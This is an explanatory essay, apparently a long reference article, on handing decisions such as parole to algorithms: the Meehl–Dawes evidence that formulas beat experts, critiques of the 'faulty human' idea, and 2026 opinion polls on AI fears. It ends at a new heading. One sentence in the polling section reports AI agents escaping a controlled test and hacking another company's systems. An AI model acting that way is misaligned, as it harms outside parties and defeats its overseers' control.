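# Handing decisions to machines: why people resist it, and whether AI erodes what makes humans distinctive

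## What it means to hand a decision to a machine, and why it has been urged

Delegating a decision to a machine means letting it settle a question that a person would otherwise settle, such as whether a prisoner is released, whether a bank makes a loan, or which applicants get an interview. Asking a machine for advice is different, because a person still makes the decision. The machine can be simple and need not be electronic. In the 1920s it could be a checklist that a clerk added up in pencil. Now it is more likely to be a statistical model or an artificial intelligence (AI) system.

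An algorithm here means any fixed procedure that turns facts about a case into an output. In their 2024 law-review essay *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi list hiring, criminal sentencing, education and lending among the fields where algorithms already play a part. Many decisions in these fields are consequential, meaning that they have a large or lasting effect on someone's life. European data protection law also singles out decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

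Many people object to this kind of delegation even after hearing that the machine makes fewer mistakes. Some dislike losing control over the outcome, and some distrust the particular mistakes that machines make. Others believe that certain decisions need a human whatever the error rate, or worry that people who hand over enough of their judgement will lose what makes humans distinctive. These objections call for different remedies. All of them are objections to a case for delegation that is older than the computer and should be considered first.

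### From advice to a decision nobody sees

A parole board, for example, must decide whether to release an eligible prisoner under supervision, based on a file and perhaps an interview. A supplier offers the board a risk-scoring system, a program that uses facts such as age, offence and earlier convictions to estimate the probability that the prisoner will commit another crime if released.

The board could put the score in the file with everything else and leave the decision to its members, which is called decision support. It could also use the score as a screen, so that prisoners above some cut-off never get a hearing and the members judge only the rest. The psychologist Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, knew of four American universities that chose students in roughly this way, using a formula to shorten the list and people to pick from what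 remained. The formula alone determined the outcome for applicants below the cut-off. The board could go further and make the score a default, which fixes the outcome unless a member overrides it with her own decision. At the far end, the system issues the letter of release or refusal itself, and no person looks at the case.

*Human machine collaboration for enhanced decision making in governance* draws on a finer scale, a taxonomy of levels of automation that Simmler and Frischknecht published in 2021. The coarse scale is enough for most of the debate over delegation, because it shows who has to act for the outcome to change. If the score is advice, nothing happens until a member decides. If it is a default, the machine's answer stands unless a member steps in, and at the far end of the scale nobody can step in.

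A system's official place on the scale may differ from its place in practice. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant in Wisconsin complained that his sentencing court had consulted COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending. He argued that the score rested partly on statistics about other people rather than on him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed and held that the tool merely gave the judge "more complete information", which places it at the advice end of the scale. Solove and Matsumi doubt that such scores remain only advice, because a judge who departs from one invites suspicion, has to justify herself at length and needs courage. They also cite an experiment by Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača, who showed participants the warnings about COMPAS that the Wisconsin court requires and found no significant effect on their decisions. A parole board that wants to know how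 much influence a score has should therefore count how often its members depart from it, rather than rely on the wording of the contract.

### The faulty human

The usual reason given for a board to want such a system is that people judge badly and machines judge better. The historian of technology Heßler (2025) recounts the history of this comparison in *Sisyphos im Maschinenraum* ("Sisyphus in the engine room"). She describes a figure she calls the faulty human, who looks slow, moody, tired or unreliable next to a supposedly perfect machine. Heßler finds traces of this pairing in the early modern period but says it only really became established in the early nineteenth century.

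In her account, the idea came from the factory, where a machine could turn out goods quickly and evenly, but also from plans for decision machines, mechanical minds whose objectivity and rationality would put irrational people out of action. She finds the same thinking in complaints about chaotic motorists, in hopes for dependable mechanical companions and in the lie detector. It is still current. Chris Urmson, who once led development of Google's self-driving cars, called humans the last "bug" in the system. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that drones have an advantage in war because they do not act from fear, rage or revenge.

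Heßler's central claim is that the faulty human is a way of describing people, not a fact about them. An error is always a departure from some standard of what is right, and somebody has to set that standard. People seem defective if the standard is a machine's regularity, but they might well rank above machines if it is the ability to notice that a case is unlike all the others. Members of her lecture audiences have objected that the description is simply true, because people are imprecise, lie, break rules and get tired, and machines do none of this. She does not dispute that a pocket calculator calculates better than a person. But she declines to repeat the comparison, since each repetition reproduces the figure of the faulty human, and instead asks who drew it, by what values and to what end.

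The idea of the faulty human can have a long history and still be accurate. A parole board that keeps releasing the wrong people gains little from learning that people have described such failings this way for two hundred years. But the history does weaken the step from "people err" to "so we need a machine". On Heßler's account, the idea of the faulty human explains how machines came to look like the solution every time. A parole board with a poor record could also try smaller caseloads, fuller files or a second reader for each case, and focusing on human faults makes those remedies easy to forget. Her evidence is mainly German, with some from the English-speaking world, so it supports a claim about a habit of thought in one region better than a claim about a universal one.

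People were not always seen as the main source of error. American engineers and psychologists who studied "human factors" during and after the Second World War still treated people as a problem, but they also found that machines had become too complex for anyone to operate unless designers simplified them. From the 1970s, attention shifted to computer faults, and people came to be seen as the ones who corrected them. In Scharf's interview *Design Shows That Machines Aren't Flawless*, Heßler says that today's AI brings a new category of error, inherent in how the systems work, and that she wants designers to make it visible.

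By the 1950s the philosopher Günther Anders had described the figure of the faulty human, and mocked it. Heßler treats him as the figure's most prominent spokesman and as part of the history she is telling. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956), Anders wrote about what he called Promethean shame, the embarrassment people feel before the quality of the things they have made. His example was a companion at an exhibition of machines who hid his hands behind his back, as though they were too clumsy to be seen there. Such shame suggests that some of the willingness to delegate has little to do with how many errors people and machines make, though it is not an argument for delegating. A board member who thinks her own judgement inferior to a precise-looking number may defer to the number whether or not it is reliable.

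### Simple formulas against experts

Other people did count the errors, and parole decisions were among the first they examined. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess took about 3,000 cases from three Illinois prisons and listed 21 facts about each man, including the nature of his crime, the length of his sentence, his age, the size of his community, the county that indicted him and his father's nationality. Burgess then counted how many of these facts favored a successful parole and how many did not, giving each the same weight.

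This study was one of roughly twenty that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book that compared forecasts made by expert judgment ("clinical") with forecasts made by a formula ("statistical"). Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's passage on the study. When two prison psychiatrists predicted success, they were right in 85 and 80 per cent of cases, slightly better than the formula's 76. When they predicted failure, they were right in only 30 and 51 per cent, against 69 for the formula.

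Predictions of failure matter most to the prisoner. If a board had acted on those forecasts, about half or more of the men the psychiatrists expected to fail would have been kept in prison even though they would have stayed out of trouble. With the formula, the share would have been just under a third. The comparison is imperfect because the psychiatrists could put a man in a "doubtful" category, and Burgess did not report how many they put there. The formula's list of facts should also give a modern reader pause, because some of its accuracy may have come from a father's nationality, which no prisoner can change.

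In the other studies Meehl reviewed, the formulas did at least as well as the experts. Dawes reports that by 1965 Meehl could name only one study in which clinicians did better, and that a colleague promptly disputed it. *Clinical versus statistical prediction (2005)*, a later assessment of Meehl's work, found that his early conclusion had held up extremely well.

Dawes went further than Meehl. The formulas in question are mostly linear models, which multiply each fact about a case by a weight and add up the results:

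score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Dawes called a model proper when a statistician chooses its weights to best fit known outcomes. In an improper model, the weights are set by hunch, drawn at random, or all made equal. Dawes made the surprising claim that improper models also beat the experts.

Dawes's main example came from his own department at the University of Oregon, where in 1969 the faculty rated 111 graduate students on a five-point scale. He asked how well those ratings could have been predicted from three things known at admission: a standard test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. He measured this by correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated .19 with the later faculty ratings. A proper model, with weights derived from half the sample, correlated .38 in the other half. Putting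 the three facts on a common scale and adding them with equal weights gave .48. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation explained, which is about 4 per cent for the committee and 23 per cent for the equal-weight sum. The committee's figure rests on only 23 students, because its rating scale had changed from year to year. All the figures cover only students who were admitted, and this narrower range tends to lower correlations.

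Such crude arithmetic works partly because the exact weights hardly matter. If x and y are unrelated and on the same scale, x + 2y and 2x + y still correlate .80 with each other, so a formula with badly wrong weights ranks people much as the right formula would, provided that each fact counts in the right direction. It also works because weights fitted to a small sample reflect chance patterns in that sample. Dawes estimated that fitted weights do better than equal ones only with at least 15 or 20 cases for every fact in the formula.

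Addition also cancels noise. Suppose M facts, each on a common scale, have an average correlation of r̄ with one another, and fact i has correlation rᵢ with the outcome. Their sum then correlates with the outcome at

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄)

The denominator equals M only if all the facts are perfectly correlated. Otherwise it is smaller, and the sum predicts better than a single fact does on average.

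Dawes also examined what happens when a researcher builds a model of an expert, a formula that imitates her past judgements, and uses it in her place. In one study, 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by a personality test. Their judgements had an average correlation of .28 with the later diagnosis, while the models of them averaged .31. Random weights with the right signs averaged .30, and equal weights reached .34. These results suggest that the models beat the psychologists mostly because they applied their weights consistently, and that the experts' own choice of weights added little.

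Experts are still needed. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features they had coded did predict survival when a statistical model combined them. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining it. He gave the machine only the job of combining the information, but on a parole board that amounts to making the decision.

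The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue that experts would sometimes do better to let a bright eight-year-old work through their caseload with a formula, and then defer to the child's answers. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's most famous example of such a formula, in which the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments separated happy couples from unhappy ones. In the first study, all twelve unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, while only two of the thirty happy couples did.

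In the last part of his article, Dawes answered two critics who complained that a correlation ignores how much worse some mistakes are than others. He replied that most social choices are comparative. A department with a fixed number of places, for example, needs only a good ranking of its applicants. The objection is stronger for parole, because a parole board has no fixed number of prisoners to release. It must decide how much risk is too much, and a ranking cannot settle that. Suppose that detaining a harmless person does harm D and releasing someone who reoffends does harm C. Release then does less expected harm than detention only if the risk of reoffending is below D / (C + D). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, and if a new crime is four times as bad, it is 20 per cent. A program can estimate the risk, but someone has to make the moral judgment of how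 large C and D are.

Dawes also met objections that were not about accuracy. A hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who did better. Psychologists later studied this reaction under the name algorithm aversion. At a Renaissance fair, he overheard a young woman complain that a university had rejected her on mere numbers, without an interview, and ask how it could tell what she was like. Dawes wrote that it could not, and that an interview would not have helped. He thought that treating people fairly showed them more respect than meeting them face to face, and that trusting one's own impressions over the evidence was a conceit that harmed applicants. This is a serious moral argument for the formula, but it assumes that she wanted a more accurate prediction, when she may have wanted a chance to be heard.

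### The argument in premises, and a reply

Stripped down, the case for delegating runs as follows.

1. People who make consequential decisions are biased, inconsistent and opaque.
2. Machines are less so.
3. Therefore machines should decide.

*Behavioral Scientist's Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satire by Jason Collins that the columnist John Naughton brought to a wider public in 2019, makes one of the better cases for handing decisions to machines. It describes a world where algorithms have always made the decisions and institutions are rashly starting to use humans instead. The supporting evidence is real. Human decisions can be biased. Judges and loan officers fall for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes must soon break, and people often decide differently according to sex, age or race where these are irrelevant. Human decisions can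 also be inconsistent. When pathologists assessed the same biopsy twice, their two judgments had a correlation of only .63.

Collins illustrates opacity with neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's work on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. Gazzaniga showed one patient's speaking hemisphere a chicken claw and the other hemisphere a snowy scene. The patient's left hand, controlled by the hemisphere that had seen the snow, picked out a shovel. Asked why, the patient immediately said that a shovel was needed to clean out the chicken shed. This shows that a person can sincerely invent a reason. It does not show how often parole board members do so, and their situation is very different from a surgical patient's.

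The satire has a serious purpose. In *My latest article at Behavioral Scientist*, Collins (2019) explains that human decisions should face the same scrutiny as algorithmic ones, and that the aim is good decisions from whatever source. This is hard to dispute, but it is a weaker claim than the conclusion that machines should decide. Even in the satire, Collins concedes that people notice anomalies that rigid algorithms miss and that a person can be held directly accountable, both of which matter to opponents of delegation. Collins is harsher on combining human and machine judgment, and reports that people working with an algorithm typically do worse than the algorithm would alone.

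Solove and Matsumi call this line of reasoning the "Awful Human Argument". They accept that people make bad decisions, but argue that this does not show that algorithms make good ones, and that comparing real people with a machine supposedly free of bias favours the machine unfairly. Their main point is that people and machines decide in different ways, so neither can be judged as simply a better or worse version of the other. Machines work on what can be counted, so handing them a decision tends to shift it towards the countable parts of a case and leave out the rest of the person. An algorithm may predict reoffending, they write, but it cannot settle how much reoffending ought to weigh in a sentence, which is the same problem as in the case of C and D.

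They overstate the case when they argue that nobody can verify a forecast of reoffending, since the future has not happened yet and the forecast itself changes what the authorities do. A board can check the forecasts for prisoners it releases by waiting some years and counting how many reoffend, as Burgess did. The argument does hold for prisoners the board keeps inside, because nobody finds out what they would have done, but a board without a machine is just as ignorant about them.

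Solove and Matsumi also argue that consistency, usually considered a virtue of machines, can be a danger. A biased person decides a limited number of cases, and unevenly, while a biased algorithm applies the same bias to every case, at a scale no person could reach. They therefore hold that consistent bias is worse than inconsistent bias. But *Behavioral Scientist*'s satire points out that people can audit an algorithm systematically and then correct it. Both can be true, depending on whether someone outside the parole system regularly tests the score and has the power to change it. If so, a consistent bias is easier to find and remove than an inconsistent one. If not, a prisoner disadvantaged by the bias will be refused by every board in the state.

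The three-line argument relies on an unstated premise, that whoever errs less should decide. This is very plausible when a decision is only a forecast. Solove and Matsumi themselves want high accuracy for landing a plane. A parole decision includes a forecast, and the record from Burgess to Dawes is good reason to think that a simple formula makes that forecast at least as well as board members do. But the decision also includes a judgement about what a community owes someone who has served most of a sentence, and no correlation with later arrests can test whether the board got that judgement right.

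### Wiener and Weizenbaum

Some people who knew the machines well worried about them early on. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that a machine must stay under control because people built it. Checkers programs could already beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice. The programmers could in principle work out how, but perhaps not until long after their criticism could be of use. Wiener wrote that automation leaves designers and operators without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

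Wiener therefore argued that anyone who starts a process he cannot efficiently interrupt should be sure that the purpose he has put into it is the one he really wants. His example was a bottle factory that a program runs for maximum output until unsaleable stock bankrupts the owner. Similarly, if a system's only goal were to minimise crimes by people on parole, the perfect solution would be to parole nobody.

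Wiener was thinking mostly of machines that work faster than their operators, but he added that the same trouble arises whenever two partners in control work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. A risk score takes a moment to compute, but its mistakes don't show up in the crime figures for years. By then the board may have used it in deciding thousands of cases.

Wiener's warning allows for delegation if people get the purpose right and can step in early enough. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, was more restrictive. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he held that people should not give some decisions to computers even if computers could make them. Heßler places him among the critics who pointed to the limits of machines, but also credits him with an ethical argument, a plea to look closely at what one delegates.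 Unlike the argument about limits, the ethical argument still holds as the technology improves. Meehl and Dawes's measurements don't answer it, because it doesn't dispute them. If parole is one of the decisions Weizenbaum had in mind, making a score more accurate would not make it right to let the score decide.

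## What the public says it fears

Weizenbaum thought that some decisions should stay with people however good the machines became. Many people seem to agree, but it is hard to tell from polls how many, because polls tend to group several different fears together. People may fear that AI systems will escape human control, or they may fear for jobs. They may dislike the idea of a machine making a particular decision, such as whether to grant parole, or they may simply want to be able to reach a person. Someone can hold any of these views without the others, and only the last two are directly about handing decisions to machines.

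One of the longest-running poll questions on AI asks American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). Between 22 and 28 June 2026, 52 per cent of 3,488 respondents were more concerned, 9 per cent were more excited and 37 per cent were both equally. The concerned share was 38 per cent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. It reached 52 per cent by the following summer and has stayed within two points of that since. The question measures a general mood rather than specific fears, so a parent worried about homework and an engineer worried about runaway machines would give the same answer.

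Poll results also depend on how the questions are asked. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 American adults from 19 to 23 March, used separate questions for concern and excitement. Eighty per cent were very or somewhat concerned and 35 per cent were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15 per cent were both.

### Fear that AI escapes control

The most direct question about losing control comes from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll of 2,051 American adults that YouGov conducted from 16 to 18 September 2026. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would misuse the models. They wanted to slow development but not stop it.

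In October 2026 the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked American adults about the speed of AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64 per cent called it "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About 8 in 10 also said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

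That last figure measures how important people think a safeguard is, and someone who considers an escape very unlikely can still want the government to prevent it. Respondents also didn't have to choose between priorities. About as many gave the same importance to protecting workers, and most gave it to the environment and to economic growth. "Too fast" is even vaguer. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the *Terminator* films but worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job.

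The autumn polls followed publicised incidents of AI agents acting without authorisation. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* recounts one in which OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. But polls had found majorities who thought AI was moving too fast even before these incidents. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly, and YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent in early May. The polls' wording and answer options differ too much to show a trend.

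The Straits Times reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The poll also found that 55 per cent thought slowing development would be good, while 13 per cent thought it would be bad. A person could worry about the companies' efforts because they distrust businesses, without having a view on whether machines can escape human control.

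Party loyalty probably affects answers to such broad questions too. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said "too fast", while a Republican president was opposing a slowdown. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a reversal between the parties. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans expressed confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44 and 56 per cent respectively. Overall confidence barely moved, which suggests that something besides the technology influenced the answers.

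People may report a fear without holding it strongly. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of these, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. They may feel powerless to prevent extinction or think it is far away. Some may have agreed with an alarming statement without believing it in the way they believe that rents are going up.

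### Fear for jobs

The questions about jobs are clearer, and the fear is growing. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 71 per cent of respondents expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in August 2024. Only 5 per cent expected more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79 per cent expect fewer jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent a year earlier.

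People are much less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In the March poll by Quinnipiac University, 70 per cent of adults expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30 per cent of the 800 employed respondents were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21 per cent in April 2025.

Fear for jobs is weak evidence of whether people trust a machine's decisions, and may even imply some respect for its abilities. The Minnesota truck driver imagined driverless trucks running day and night on his interstate, and nobody would pay for those unless they worked. Someone can oppose a machine because they expect it to do a job well, and making it more accurate would then strengthen their objection.

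### Discomfort with a machine that decides

Questions about particular tasks come closer to measuring attitudes to delegation. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* reports a YouGov survey of 2,500 American adults, conducted between 16 and 19 March 2026. Respondents were comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online. They were less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis, where a mistake would do them more harm. This could reflect a belief that machines should not decide consequential matters, or just a belief that they aren't good enough yet.

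Gallup has asked Americans how AI compares with people at several tasks, including driving, medical advice and financial advice. In 2026 they still rated AI worse on every task that Gallup had also asked about in 2023. The gap has narrowed for most of these tasks, as more people now think AI does about as well as a person, but the share who rate it worse at hiring recommendations has hardly changed. Polls only on whether people are comfortable with an AI doctor or recruiter therefore can't show whether people object to handing the decision to a machine or expect the machine to do it badly.

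Quinnipiac University interviewers asked people to suppose it were proven that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human, and then asked whose reading they would rely on. Eighty-one per cent chose AI and a human together, 14 per cent a human alone and 3 per cent AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took the result as a sign of how little people trust AI.

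The question does not fully support that reading. Respondents heard that the AI was more accurate than a human, but not that it was more accurate than an AI and a human working together, and they could naturally assume that two readers catch more than one. Collins's evidence on people working with algorithms suggests that this assumption is often wrong, but nobody told the respondents that. Only the 14 per cent who wanted a human alone clearly rejected an option they had just heard was more accurate, so only they fit the definition of algorithm aversion, which is a preference for human judgement even when the algorithm is known to do at least as well.

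Rutgers researchers surveyed 5,154 American adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. They asked how large a part AI should play in five decisions: parole, hiring, lending, university admission and who gets a medical procedure first. This question corresponds to the scale from advice to full delegation. For each decision, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised. Between 45 and 54 per cent, depending on the decision, said AI should play no part. Thirty-four per cent would let it assist with hiring, and 26 per cent with parole.

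Support for using AI in parole decisions is low even when it would only assist. At best, little more than a third of respondents would let it either assist or decide alone. American courts already go further than most of these respondents would like, as the use of COMPAS in Wisconsin shows. The results should be read with some caution because the sample came from an opt-in online panel, though the researchers weighted it to match the population. The questions were also about "AI", which people in 2026 probably associate with chatbots. A parole board's tool may be closer to Burgess's list of 21 facts, and people might judge a checklist more favorably.

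People also dislike taking orders from a machine. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 80 per cent of respondents said they would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules. Shift schedules rarely have serious consequences, so high stakes cannot fully explain this dislike.

### Wanting a person within reach

In April and May 2026, researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked Americans about a legal right to a human instead of AI, which European data protection law already grants in part. Support was 79 per cent for medical care, 76 per cent for legal proceedings and 74 per cent for education. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that the survey of 2,122 adults found support across party lines and among those who viewed AI most positively.

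It makes sense that AI's admirers want a human available, because they can want that and still want the machine to decide. A prisoner might accept that a program estimates his risk better than the board would, and still want somebody to explain the result, correct a wrong date in his file or listen to him. The young woman whom Dawes overheard at the fair may have wanted something similar. On a question much closer to delegation, 81 per cent in the same survey had little or no trust in AI to decide a court case. The two figures for courts are close, but a court could satisfy one group and not the other. Putting a friendly clerk in front of an automated judge would arguably meet the demand for a human to talk to, but it would do nothing for those who don't trust the judge.

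Most people also want to know when a machine is judging them. About three-quarters of respondents to the Rutgers survey wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose it, and fewer than 6 per cent disagreed with any of these requirements.

### Which uses people accept

If discomfort depends on the use, researchers should be able to work out which features of a use cause it. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) collected judgements of 100 uses from 589 Americans, who matched the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant saw 12 uses, ticked which of five qualities each one had (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, reduces accountability), and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons to 6.01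 for thanking an AI assistant.

The researchers then predicted the average acceptability rating of each use from the share of people who ticked each quality. They fitted the model to 99 uses, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for all 100. The predictions accounted for 91.4 per cent of the variation in average ratings, compared with 69.6 per cent when the model included only risk and benefit. Arguing only that a machine does more good and less harm therefore leaves out a substantial part of what people object to.

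For uses by organisations, which are the ones that matter for parole, hiring and lending, the fitted formula was

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

where each quality runs from 0, if nobody ticked it, to 1, if everybody did. Suppose that half the public thinks a parole system risky, 60 per cent see a benefit, 10 per cent find it dishonest, 40 per cent unnatural, and 60 per cent think it reduces accountability. The predicted rating is 3.9, just on the unacceptable side of the midpoint. Halving the share who see a risk would lift it to about 4.3. Cutting the share who see reduced accountability from 60 to 20 per cent would have almost the same effect. These inputs are invented, and the formula describes a correlation, so a real reform might not move opinion this much. But it does suggest that a board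 could gain as much acceptance by making someone clearly answerable for the system as by persuading people that the system is safe. For personal uses, such as asking an assistant for advice, accountability made almost no difference and benefit mattered most.

The figure of 91.4 per cent probably makes the theory look stronger than it is. People who already dislike a use may tick every bad quality on the list, so the qualities may reflect their verdict rather than explain it. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by averaging the ticks of people who found a use acceptable with those of people who found it unacceptable, so that neither group could skew the measure. The qualities then predicted 46.6 per cent of the variation, which is still a lot. The model also predicts average ratings far better than it could predict individual ones, because only 36.7 per cent of the variation in individual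 ratings came from differences between the uses. Much of the rest reflects disagreement between people.

### Where countries differ

Nearly all of this evidence is American, and Americans are unusually worried. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* uses the same question about concern and excitement in 25 countries. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025 and 5,023 Americans that June. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 per cent were more excited. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited. The lowest figures were 16 per cent in South Korea and 19 per cent in India, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

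Within many countries, people who have heard a lot about AI are more excited about it. In South Korea, for example, 39 per cent of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, against 19 per cent of those who had heard a little (Pew Research Center, 2025). But awareness alone does not explain the differences between countries. Americans were among the most worried, though about half had heard a lot about AI, while Indians were among the least worried, though only 14 per cent had.

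Trust in government may matter more. In India, 89 per cent of people trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22 per cent in Greece. Americans were almost evenly split. Pew Research Center also found that people who are more enthusiastic about AI generally have more trust in their own country to regulate it. Some apparent fear of machines may therefore be doubt about the people who are supposed to supervise them. Pew asked only about AI in daily life, so these figures don't show how Koreans or Indians would feel about a machine deciding parole.

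Older adults were more worried than younger ones in 18 of the 25 countries. In the United States, younger adults have since become more pessimistic than older ones. By February 2026, 48 per cent of Americans under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over, according to Pew Research Center.

### Using what one says one fears

Americans keep adopting AI despite their complaints about it. The share who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50 per cent in November 2024 to 72 per cent in the summer of 2026, according to Rutgers. Frequent use doesn't seem to reduce worry much. Forty-eight per cent of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

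What people say about AI contrasts most sharply with what they do in health care. Ohio State University's medical centre commissioned a survey of 1,007 people, conducted from 16 to 20 January 2026 (HealthDay, 2026). Forty-two per cent were open to AI as part of their health care, down from 52 per cent in 2024. Yet 51 per cent said they had used AI to make an important health care decision without consulting a doctor or another professional.

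The two figures are less contradictory than they seem. At least 9 per cent of the sample had used AI this way without being open to it. That minimum assumes that everyone who was open to AI had also used it this way, so the true share may be much larger.

The 51 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with other surveys. Pew Research Center, in February, and Quinnipiac University, in March, both found that only 20 per cent of adults used AI for medical advice. Perhaps respondents counted the AI summaries that now appear above search results, which 60 per cent of adults read. They may also have been thinking of smaller decisions than choosing a treatment, such as whether a rash can wait until Monday, which is important if the rash turns out to be serious. In the Ohio State survey, 62 per cent had used AI to understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care, but only 25 per cent had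 used it to compare treatments or help choose one.

Some gap between attitude and behaviour surely remains. Ravi Tripathi, the medical centre's chief informatics officer, attributes the fall in openness to a hype cycle, in which people first expect a new technology to fix everything and then learn its limits. He expects openness to recover within two to five years. A hype cycle might explain why people became less open to the technology, but not why so many rely on it anyway.

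Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI considered its uses more acceptable, which gives some support to his forecast. The correlation was weak, at .22, and it may arise because people who approve of AI are more likely to use it. Americans have not become more comfortable with AI despite the rapid spread of chatbots since 2024, which suggests that use alone does not produce approval.

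A better explanation is that the two health questions describe different situations. AI "as part of my care" suggests something that a hospital does to a patient, who may not know about it and can't easily refuse. A patient using a chatbot at home has chosen to consult it and can ignore its answer. Skipping the doctor may be unwise, but the decision is still hers. On this account, people object to losing control over the decision more than to the machine itself, which would also explain why so many dislike the idea of an AI boss and so few mind an AI proofreader.

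Not all use is voluntary, though. In the Rutgers survey, 31 per cent of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. Some harms also result from many people's combined choices. A job applicant may believe AI is ruining recruitment and still let it write her cover letter, because the other applicants do and her abstaining would change nothing. Her use of it would reveal very little about her view of the technology. It would be just as hasty to treat the fear as the true attitude and the use as a lapse, because people can tell a pollster they are worried without giving anything up. It takes an experiment to find out what they would give up to keep a machine from deciding.

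### Tool and thinking machine

The mixture of approval and unease is much older than chatbots. In *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution* (1970), Robert S. Lee analysed a nationwide study of Americans' beliefs about computers and found two independent attitudes. One was a view of the computer as a useful tool that served human purposes. The other was a view of it as an awesome and rather unsettling thinking machine that could do what only people had done before. People who thought computers were useful were about as likely as anyone else to be disturbed by the thinking machine.

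If that still holds, people shouldn't be placed on a single line from friendly to hostile. A woman who asks a chatbot about her symptoms every week and wants AI kept out of parole hearings need not be confused. She may value the tool and be uneasy about the thinking machine. When asked whether she is more excited or more concerned, she has to average the two.

The attitudes may be less separate now than they were. Few of Lee's contemporaries had ever used a computer, and they knew thinking machines mostly from stories. Today the same program can correct a letter and hold a conversation, so people encounter the tool and the thinking machine together. But Lee's result counts against the hope that unease will fade once the technology proves useful enough, since many people in his data were convinced that computers were useful and were still uneasy.

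## Why people prefer a human who errs to a machine that errs less

Unlike pollsters, experimenters can pay people for accuracy and see whether they still reject a more accurate machine. In the best-known experiments, many people rejected the machine and earned less as a result. In other experiments, though, people gave a number more weight when told that an algorithm had produced it. Both findings can be true because the participants faced different choices.

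### What counts as algorithm aversion

Under the strict definition, people show algorithm aversion only if they know the algorithm does at least as well as the human. Researchers often use the term more loosely. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, find researchers applying it to people who prefer a human when the algorithm does better, when nobody knows which does better, and even when the human does better.

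Other attitudes can lead to the same refusal. Suppose a member of a parole board votes against using a risk score. She may have looked at its record and found it poor, which is justified distrust, and a more accurate score would change her mind. She may dislike new procedures of any kind, and would then also resist a new paper questionnaire but might accept the score after a few years. Or she may want to keep the decision in her own hands, and would be just as unwilling to leave it to a colleague. Real people mix these motives, but an experimenter can separate them by changing one thing at a time, such as by replacing the machine with another person.

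### Betting against the better forecaster

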